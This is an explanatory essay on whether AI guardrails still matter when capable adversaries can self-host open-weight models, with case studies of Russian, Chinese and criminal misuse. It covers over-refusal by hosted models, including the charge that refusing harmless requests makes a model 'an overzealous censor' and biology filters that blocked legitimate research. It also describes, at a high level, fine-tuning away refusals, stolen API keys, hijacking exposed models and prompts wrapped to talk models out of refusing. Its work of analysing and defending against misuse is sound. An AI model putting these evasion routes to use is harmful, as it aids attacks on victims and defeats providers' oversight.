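# Do AI safety guardrails matter when capable adversaries can run their own models?

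## What guardrails do, and what is lost when a model is self-hosted

AI guardrails are the safeguards a company puts on a publicly available model to keep people from using it to cause harm. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for suspicious use, bans abusive accounts and sometimes verifies customers' identities. Almost all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. But some developers let anyone download their models, and they can't see how people use copies run in private.

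People disagree about how much guardrails achieve when capable adversaries can run their own models. Some argue that guardrails miss the adversaries who matter most, since a state or an organised group can self-host. Others argue that most attackers still use commercial services, where guardrails slow them down and help expose them. Critics of restriction add that it can hinder those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them.

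### Hosted and open-weight models

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a computer uses them to turn a request into an answer. The risk of misuse depends heavily on who holds the file.

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, stays on its provider's servers. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file "for anyone to download and run", as Lambert (2026) put it in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. Lambert's examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and code. The *International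 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a spectrum of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models with nothing withheld.

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one controls. Good reasons to do this include keeping patient records inside a hospital and adapting a model to a language that no large company serves. An open-weight model can also run on rented cloud computers, or on a platform that offers ready-made models to its customers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer does not see requests by default in any of these settings. A platform's operator knows which model it is serving and could agree with the developer to monitor use, but there is no such third party when the model runs on a private machine.

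### Which guardrails survive a download

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the provider needs over where the model runs. This predicts fairly well which safeguards remain after someone downloads the model. The download includes the safeguards trained into the weights but not the rest, which stay on the provider's servers.

Developers mostly train a model to refuse harmful requests by having people rate its answers and then training it towards the answers they rated well. These refusals are in the weights, so a freshly downloaded model will still turn down many harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals with further training, producing a stripped model. OpenAI acknowledges that after the release of its gpt-oss models, "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals", and that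 the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do this. That gives some protection against casual misuse, but it is weak because one skilled person can strip a model and pass the copy to people with no skill. Kapoor and colleagues describe much the same pattern with image generators, where non-experts make sexual images of real people using versions that somebody else has adapted.

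Filters on input and output are separate programs from the model, so they don't come with its weights. Anthropic describes the ones that guard its Claude Fable 5 model against misuse for hacking as AI systems that run alongside the model and sort requests into four categories. They are meant to block the most dangerous requests, such as writing ransomware. They also block work that is risky but routine for security professionals, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. They allow many lower-risk requests that have both honest and hostile uses, and they are not intended to stop ordinary defensive work such as installing patches. OpenAI warns businesses building on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted models, which an attacker has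 no reason to do.

Monitoring can detect misuse that a filter would miss when checking a single exchange. An attacker can divide an operation into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detecting this requires storing data long enough to compare activity across time and accounts, and the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5. When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the developer has no records of that use to compare.

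Account bans need identity checks because a ban does little to stop an attacker who can easily open another account. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy and for sign-ups from unsupported countries, among other reasons. For some uses, it now asks for a physical government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A self-hosted model has no accounts, though developers can put conditions on who may download the weights. Kapoor and colleagues consider such conditions hard to enforce or verify, and cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence.

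As a last resort, a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic disputed the grounds in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) but complied. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Tom's Hardware reported that before the relaunch Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the bypass technique behind the dispute. The developer of an open-weight model can neither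 withdraw the copies people have downloaded nor add a filter to them. Bengio and colleagues regard deleting the model from download sites as a real barrier to casual users, but a motivated person will find the file elsewhere.

### Other routes to a substitute

Attackers can get around a provider without downloading a model. They can try a rival company with laxer rules, use stolen access keys, or get access through resellers, who supply people the provider would not serve directly. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from business customers. In all three cases, the model still runs on someone else's servers. A thief using a stolen key gets past the identity check, and any ban falls on the key's owner, but the provider's filters and monitoring still apply to every request.

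Stealing a model's weights removes that remaining exposure. The thief would have a stronger model than most of those available for download and could remove any of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. An adversary can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities.

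*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models each of these routes as having a rate of success. If the routes are independent and their rates are constant, the rates add up, and the expected wait for a substitute is one divided by their sum. As a baseline, the paper assumes a combined rate of 0.95 a year for a sophisticated adversary, which gives an expected wait of about 1.05 years. This rate was not measured. If one route contributed 0.5 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, closing it would lower the combined rate to 0.45 and lengthen the expected wait to about 2.2 years. That delay is worthwhile, but the adversary would still eventually obtain a substitute.

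A self-hosted model only has to be good enough for the task to replace a hosted one. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. The same open-weight model may therefore be a full substitute for a hosted model in producing propaganda but a poor one in hacking.

### Who the attackers are

Kapoor and colleagues write that any analysis of misuse should identify the attackers and their resources, because an individual hacker and a state-backed team work differently. Most of the evidence on AI misuse fits into four classes of attacker.

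State services are the intelligence, military and propaganda arms of governments. They have salaried staff and long time horizons, and can usually pay for hardware and people to run a model on it. Organised criminals are groups that attack for profit, with some division of labour and money to spend on tools. State services and criminal groups are capable adversaries if they have the skill and money to find another model when one refuses. Opportunistic attackers are individuals or small groups who use whatever is easiest to reach. A refusal may be enough to stop them, or they may just move on to the next free website. Lone violent actors want to injure or kill, and work without an organisation. They differ from opportunistic attackers more in the harm they intend than in their means. Few of them will succeed, but one success could be terrible, so an average over many attempts is a poor measure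 of the risk they pose.

### Marginal risk and marginal value

A safeguard is best judged against what would have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models, calling for analysts to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that such a model adds beyond hosted models and older technology such as web search. In their six-step framework, the analyst identifies the threat, establishes how much of it existed before open models, lists the defences already in place, presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily society could defend against any new risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

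They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also analysed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented, because the image models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone and users of an open model could easily avoid restrictions that hosted services could enforce. The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and now looks outdated. Anthropic now tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

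That rule uses marginal reasoning, as does Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. One of the scale's examples concerns Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could discover the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it then would rate as serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in marginal reasoning, which is that each new release may add only a little risk to what is already available, but a long series of releases can add a lot.

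The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Their marginal value is the harm they prevent beyond what would have been prevented anyway, and a simple product can keep track of it. The formula is a bookkeeping device made up for this comparison, not a result from the literature:

V = H × p × b × (1 − s)

H is the harm that attackers attempt with AI, in any convenient unit. The share of attempts they make on hosted models is p, and b is the chance that guardrails block such an attempt. The last term, s, is the share of the lost ability that a substitute restores. If the substitute is perfect, s equals 1 and the guardrails prevent nothing, however well they work. Here are two invented cases:

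| Attacker | H | p | b | s | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attacker | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64.8 |
| State propaganda unit | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The unskilled attacker directs 90 of the 100 units of harm through hosted models, and guardrails block 72 of those. A substitute model restores 7.2 units, a tenth of the blocked harm, so guardrails prevent 64.8 units overall. The propaganda unit directs only 30 units of harm through hosted models. Guardrails block 24 of those, but it recovers 22.8 with another model, so guardrails prevent only 1.2 units overall.

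The results differ by a factor of 54. A factor of 3 comes from how much each attacker relies on hosted models, and a factor of 18 from how well a substitute works for each. Guardrail quality contributes nothing to the difference, because b is the same in both rows. If anything, this overstates how well guardrails block a state unit, which should be better at evading them. Even perfect blocking would raise the second figure only to 1.5. Most disagreement about guardrails is therefore about p and s. Both are hard to observe, and s varies with the task. It also depends partly on how far the best downloadable models trail the best hosted ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts that lag at about four months.

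The formula takes p as given, but guardrails may have driven some attackers to weaker private models, and in that case guardrails deserve credit for the ability those attackers gave up. The formula also omits the value of what a provider learns by monitoring use. A provider that detects the propaganda unit can link its accounts and study its methods, even if blocking it achieves almost nothing. Anthropic gives the study of jailbreaks as one reason for keeping customers' data.

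V also does not subtract the burden guardrails place on honest users. Anthropic deliberately sets its hacking filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Many companies in regulated industries found the 30-day storage of their data hard to accept, and Anthropic has since designed a version that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Biologists have fared worse, because even after Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards, the model still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. The company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

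## The first view: capable adversaries run their own models, so guardrails miss them

An attacker who can easily switch to another model loses little when one refuses. On one view, the best-resourced attackers can usually do this, so refusals mostly affect people who were never much of a threat. People who hold this view would put the main defences where attacks reach their victims, such as email systems and social media.

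Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued for this view since 2024. They claim that models often can't tell when a request is harmful, and that well-funded adversaries can find another model anyway. Kapoor also led the work on the marginal risk of open-weight models.

### What a model can't know

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example. In phishing, an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and ask the recipient to open the attached file. All the harm is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

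They find the same problem with propaganda. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise real news accurately, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They also argue that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse to help every bioengineer to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist.

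Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to multi-step attacks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their example, an attacker collects personal details from social media, picks a target, writes a tailored message and then exploits accounts with the passwords victims give away. They say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious and that only the attacker's own software, which links the tasks, makes the purpose clear. The earlier steps do look like ordinary marketing, but the claim goes too far because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to use stolen passwords.

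The argument is much stronger against refusals than against monitoring, since an investigator can compare hundreds of requests from one account with a propaganda campaign that has already appeared online. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and consider it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model. They also think the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some attackers, and suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. An attacker who self-hosts would ignore such a rule.

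### Substitutes and the case for defending elsewhere

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, writing that adversaries, "especially nation-states", can match the most advanced models within months. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a scarce material that inspectors can track. AI, they argue, has no such physical bottleneck because its core techniques are well known. They had already argued in their 2025 essay that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a state or a well-funded organisation.

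If this view is right, refusals mainly affect people who lack the means or motive to use another model, many of whom have done nothing wrong. The 2024 essay compares a model that refuses harmless requests to "an overzealous censor", and the biology safeguards that made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development fit that description.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on defending "attack surfaces", the places where attackers use a model's output. They would counter phishing with email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses, browser protections and staff training. They would counter biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. To prevent hacking, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, along with rewards for people who report flaws. These defences work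 whichever model the attacker used, even if the attacker used none. Restricting access to AI, by contrast, "relies on a single chokepoint", which one breakthrough that made training cheaper could remove.

They grant that refusals create friction for casual attackers, and they support refusing to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally put sexual images of non-consenting adults in the same class, then corrected themselves because a model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a reasonable tradeoff, because society loses much less from it than from a refusal to write emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their first essay, objects to blanket statements that rule out safety measures at any one level. Given these concessions, the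 disagreement is mostly about where to put the main effort.

The proposal is weakest on who will build the downstream defences. The 2024 essay admits that these defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and the 2026 essay calls governments' record on this kind of preparation underwhelming. The proposal's own precedent, early internet worms, is not very comforting either. Better software and faster patching eventually addressed the problem, but for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. A hospital that hasn't yet improved its security is still vulnerable, so even a few months' delay in attackers' access to the best models could be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run.

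Their claim about substitutes is also more a forecast than a finding. The 2026 essay gives no example of an adversary that lost access to one model and replaced it with another. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complained of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. Investigators have helped fill that gap by following a Russian propaganda network as it moved from a commercial model to one of its own.

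### CopyCop's first two years

Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers and propagandists, calls the network CopyCop, while others call it Storm-1516. It runs websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the sites. Dougan has support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

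Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of twelve websites that had already published more than 19,000 articles when the company identified it in March 2024. The operators took stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and used a language model to translate and rewrite them with a political slant. Each site appeared to upload new material automatically every hour.

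Nobody seems to have checked the results. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model to write a conservative version that opposed President Macron's liberal policies and favoured working-class French citizens. An article about weapons in Ukraine ended with a note that the summary had a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". Another leftover note described the text as presenting Donald Trump and Russia positively and the Democrats negatively. Recorded Future concluded from these and other traces that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

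This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Rewriting a news story from a conservative position is a legitimate request that an honest opinion columnist might make. The harm came from publishing the result under the name of a newspaper that did not exist. At this stage the network didn't need its own model, because a commercial one was rewriting the stories.

### The move to private servers

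By September 2025 the network had probably changed models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) judges it very likely that the operators were hosting their own models and had stopped relying on commercial providers. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had earlier reported that the GRU helped to pay for the servers. Recorded Future found further evidence:

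- In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of a chat program that people commonly use with self-hosted models.
- In an interview with French media in June, Dougan claimed to run models privately, and the footage showed a script that called software for doing so.
- At a round table in Moscow that January, Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, and described asking the Russian state news agency TASS for articles with which to train Western models further.

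Which model was used is less certain. An article from February 2025 included a stray line of model output giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. That is close to the March 2023 cutoff of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and models often get this date slightly wrong. Recorded Future's analysts named as candidates the two most popular uncensored versions of that model on public download sites. The report calls them "likely" in its summary but only "potentially" correct in the detailed discussion. This is a sensible guess, but the evidence would fit other versions too.

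The reason for the change is also unclear. Dougan complained in Moscow that Western models were biased and that there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. That is different from complaining about refusals, and the 2024 articles show that a commercial model produced slanted stories on request. Recorded Future doesn't report that a ban forced the network out. The operators may have wanted to avoid detection. Recorded Future noticed in 2024 that they measured their web traffic with open-source software, and suggested that sanctioned groups would find it increasingly hard to use services like Google Analytics undetected. If the operators changed language models for the same reason, a provider's monitoring affected the network even though it didn't stop it.

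Self-hosting seems to have lowered the quality of the network's output. Recorded Future says that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and thinks this hampered the operators, who wanted articles in a fixed data format that their software could publish automatically. Sometimes the model instead generated a note that the source text was unclear and more context was needed, and the note appeared on a website. A supposed exclusive about a Russian attack plan ended with a line from the model describing its rewrite as clear and concise.

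Such mistakes help investigators, but they are weak evidence that the private model was worse. The network made the same kind of mistake in 2024, when it was very likely using OpenAI's models, so careless automation could explain many of the errors. Recorded Future doesn't report errors per article before and after the switch, which a fair comparison would need.

The errors did not stop the network from growing. It set up more than 300 websites between January 2025 and the September report. At least 141 of them posed as French media. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, three languages it had never used before. A small model that anyone could download was evidently good enough for this work.

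### How much the private model mattered

Recorded Future found CopyCop's methods broadly unchanged, with only marginal improvements in reach, resilience and credibility. It lists the network's self-hosted models among those improvements.

Of the 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original fabrications or received any mention on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep these sites in reserve until they need somewhere to plant a story. The rewritten news makes a site look like a real newspaper in the meantime.

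People made the stories that attracted attention. In 2024 Recorded Future distinguished the many machine-written articles from a smaller number that the operators had made by hand. One of the handmade stories falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home, Highgrove House, for £20 million. A single social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Pro-Russian influencers and other propaganda networks spread such stories, and the language model contributed little to their spread.

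The network does use AI in some of its most successful material, including faked videos of supposed whistleblowers, but the video and voice tools are separate from the Llama models that rewrite the news. CopyCop shows that a capable adversary can replace a hosted language model for a fairly easy task, and that the task may not have mattered much to the campaign. If OpenAI had blocked every request in 2024, the websites would have looked emptier, but the influencers would still have had the Highgrove story to share. We can't infer much from this case about harder work such as hacking.

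### The network in 2026

CopyCop has since become more active. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that counted more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023. In the first three months of 2026, the network produced them at twice the rate of a year earlier. One false story about a townhouse drew 19.8 million views, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence told Bloomberg that a GRU unit had paid for the network's servers and AI tools.

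Platforms can act against propagandists whichever model they use, but the investigation also suggests that this defence depends on the platform's willingness to act. The account that had spread the most fakes was on X and had more than 630,000 followers. X banned it after Bloomberg got in touch, then reinstated it a week later without explanation.

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, reports that the data includes a simulation of the campaign's central program, which Dougan wrote to distribute articles in bulk with the help of AI. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, describes messages from a man whom earlier media reports place in GRU Unit 29155. In 2022 and 2023 this man regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running fake websites. These messages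 strengthen the evidence of state backing. But the payments were for websites and came before Meta released Llama 3, so the claim that the GRU paid for the AI servers still rests on the earlier reports.

The leaked messages also suggest that self-hosting takes fewer resources than one might expect of a state operation. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, portrays Dougan as broke, frustrated with Russian internet censorship and increasingly tiresome to the security officials who were supposed to be his customers. Lyndell thinks he received virtually no money for the work. The operation seems to have needed only one technically skilled contractor and someone else to pay for the servers, which many criminal groups could manage.

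Not every propagandist who can self-host a model does so. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). The operators hid their location with VPNs but still used a hosted model, long after CopyCop had shown that propagandists could run their own. Some of their content didn't require a model at all. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that in a sample of 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

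### Criminal chatbots and ransomware gangs

Criminals can also replace a model that refuses them, even without their own server. Sellers on underground forums advertise "uncensored" chatbots under names such as WormGPT. A seller can run one of these on an open-weight model with its guardrails removed. The seller can also pass customers' requests to an ordinary hosted model, with instructions meant to overcome its refusals, and charge a markup.

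A chatbot built on a stripped model looks much the same to a buyer as one that resells a hosted model, but a provider controls only the hosted model. The provider could cut off all of a reseller's customers with a single ban, at least until the reseller opens new accounts. The number of criminal chatbots on sale is therefore a poor measure of how many criminals have escaped guardrails, unless investigators also identify the model behind each one.

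Evidence from ransomware gangs should be read with the same care. These gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Affiliates often carry out the break-ins for a share of the money. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reports that affiliates of two such gangs had built AI into their intrusions. SOCRadar, a security company, found seven of the affiliates' servers exposed on the internet. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the servers held stolen passwords and 46 versions of the program that encrypts victims' files. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations and that people approved the AI's work.

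This shows that organised criminals find AI useful in real attacks. It would support the first view only to the extent that the criminals used models no provider could monitor. The discovery also suggests that attackers who run their own systems to avoid a provider's monitoring have trouble keeping everyone else out. The affiliates were discovered because they left servers open, and hackers obtained years of Dougan's messages.

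### Hijacking other people's models

Some attackers don't even pay for a server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec detected in the summer of 2026. The tool searches the internet for AI models that their owners have left unprotected, then uses them to plan and carry out attacks.

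Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The tool's operators took it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which were to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, another request arrived from a different address with a script for installing the mining software.

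The decoy never carried out these instructions, so the episode shows what the operators wanted to do, but not how well it would have worked. Others also probed the decoy. It received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, mostly from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings.

An attacker who hijacks a model running on someone else's server gets some of the advantages of self-hosting while the owner pays for the computing. The attacker stays anonymous and has no account that a provider could ban. The most direct remedy is for owners to secure their servers, which the model's developer can't do for them.

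Hijackers also escape a provider's guardrails when they find a self-hosted model, but some of their targets are gateways to a company's paid account with a commercial provider, whose filters still apply. Markovic reports that the operators wrapped their requests in text designed to talk a commercial model out of refusing, and presented password theft as routine programming work. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected to find only models with their guardrails removed.

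## The second view: most attackers still use hosted models, where guardrails slow and expose them

CopyCop gave up commercial language models, but many attackers still use them. AI companies keep finding spies, thieves and propagandists among their customers, including some who could probably run a model themselves. The argument for guardrails is that attackers want the model that does the job best with the least trouble, and most don't want to buy hardware and maintain a private model that works less well. While they use a hosted model, its provider can refuse their requests, ban their accounts and study what they were doing.

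Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models, which have the strictest filters. That may be because the filters work, or because attackers had less time to use Fable 5, which was a recent release and which Anthropic had switched off for part of June.

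### Russian spies on a commercial service

One of the groups, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, spied, apparently for the Russian state. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

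The spies used Claude for tasks from selecting targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. They also designed AI agents to check whether security software had detected their malware, and to keep altering the malware until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated process.

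A state intelligence service could presumably have run its own model, but this one used a commercial American product. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Perhaps Claude was better at long technical tasks, or just convenient. The spies may also have used private models for other work that Anthropic never saw.

The case is good evidence that capable adversaries will use hosted models, but much weaker evidence that guardrails will stop them. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the group's requests Claude refused, or how long the group was active before the company disrupted it. By then the spies had stolen a great deal. The clearer benefit is that Anthropic could see which organisations the spies were targeting and which tools they were building, and share this with authorities and other companies.

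### Thieves who use other people's accounts

ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates who had used Claude to break into companies. The suspects took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

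The affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services. One affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, relying entirely on stolen keys for AI access. The hacktivist mixed their requests with those of the keys' rightful owners and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

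Anthropic's filters and monitoring still covered these requests but took weeks to stop either attacker. Defenders of guardrails can reply that Anthropic eventually found both attackers, which it could not have done if they had used a private model.

The theft of keys doesn't prove that criminals prefer the best hosted models, because a thief can also sell a key, use computing that somebody else pays for, and make the activity look like the owner's. Better evidence comes from a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model while stealing their passwords. The fraud only made sense if people wanted Claude in particular. Another criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. All of the attempts to reach the model failed, so restricting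 access worked at least against this attacker.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what ordinary attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose accounts with enough recorded detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so the 832 are neither all the accounts banned in that year nor a random sample of them.

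The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more people using Claude for work that implies existing access to a victim's network, such as looking for user accounts there. They say the number of people using AI for hacking is growing too, but a selected sample can't establish that.

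Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill is part of the score, so the team removed it and compared it with the rest. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28, r² ≈ 0.08), meaning that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

If this is right, it supports the second view, because unskilled people are the least likely to set up their own model. If they can be nearly as dangerous as experts, a guardrail that stops only the unskilled is still worth having. But the score measures how worrying someone's use of Claude looked, and according to the study, it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Malware that nobody used can score high. The sample also leaves out experts who escaped detection or used private models, and beginners who did too little to classify, so the link between skill and risk among all attackers could be quite different.

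The study is more useful for showing when attackers turn to a model. About 69% of the accounts sought help with building attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. They scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Much of what the company sees is therefore preparation, which gives it a chance to act before anyone is harmed, but the most dangerous users are more likely to be in the middle of an attack.

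Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software on the user's computer. Hosted models are appealing partly because they come with tools like this. People can connect open-weight models to similar tools, but they have to do the setup themselves.

### What operators reveal to a provider

A provider can learn a lot from a user's activity even when the model never refuses a request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote comments and made comic strips in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for their rising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Both used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China.

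The operators were using American AI to attack American AI, even though anyone could download a good Chinese model. OpenAI found this ironic and said it could not determine the reason. The choice is also odd because China's strategy for such campaigns emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI had learned of that strategy from an operator who targeted Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT may have written more convincing American English, or the operators may not have minded losing an account they could easily replace.

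The attackers lost their secrecy by using a hosted model. The data-centre group asked ChatGPT to edit its internal work reports, which explained how it planned to make fake accounts look trustworthy, keep spares in reserve and avoid detection by Facebook. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients.

Banning the China-linked operatives from ChatGPT probably prevented very little harm. Most of the posts OpenAI found had attracted little or no attention, and it put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying the debate over data centers "existed already" when the operation tried to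 interfere in it.

A Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America seems to have been more successful. OpenAI describes it in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

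A model that refused to write propaganda would have made little difference to this group. But the group's reports gave OpenAI an inside account of the operation, which is hard to get any other way. That account still needs checking, since people reporting to their boss have a reason to exaggerate their success.

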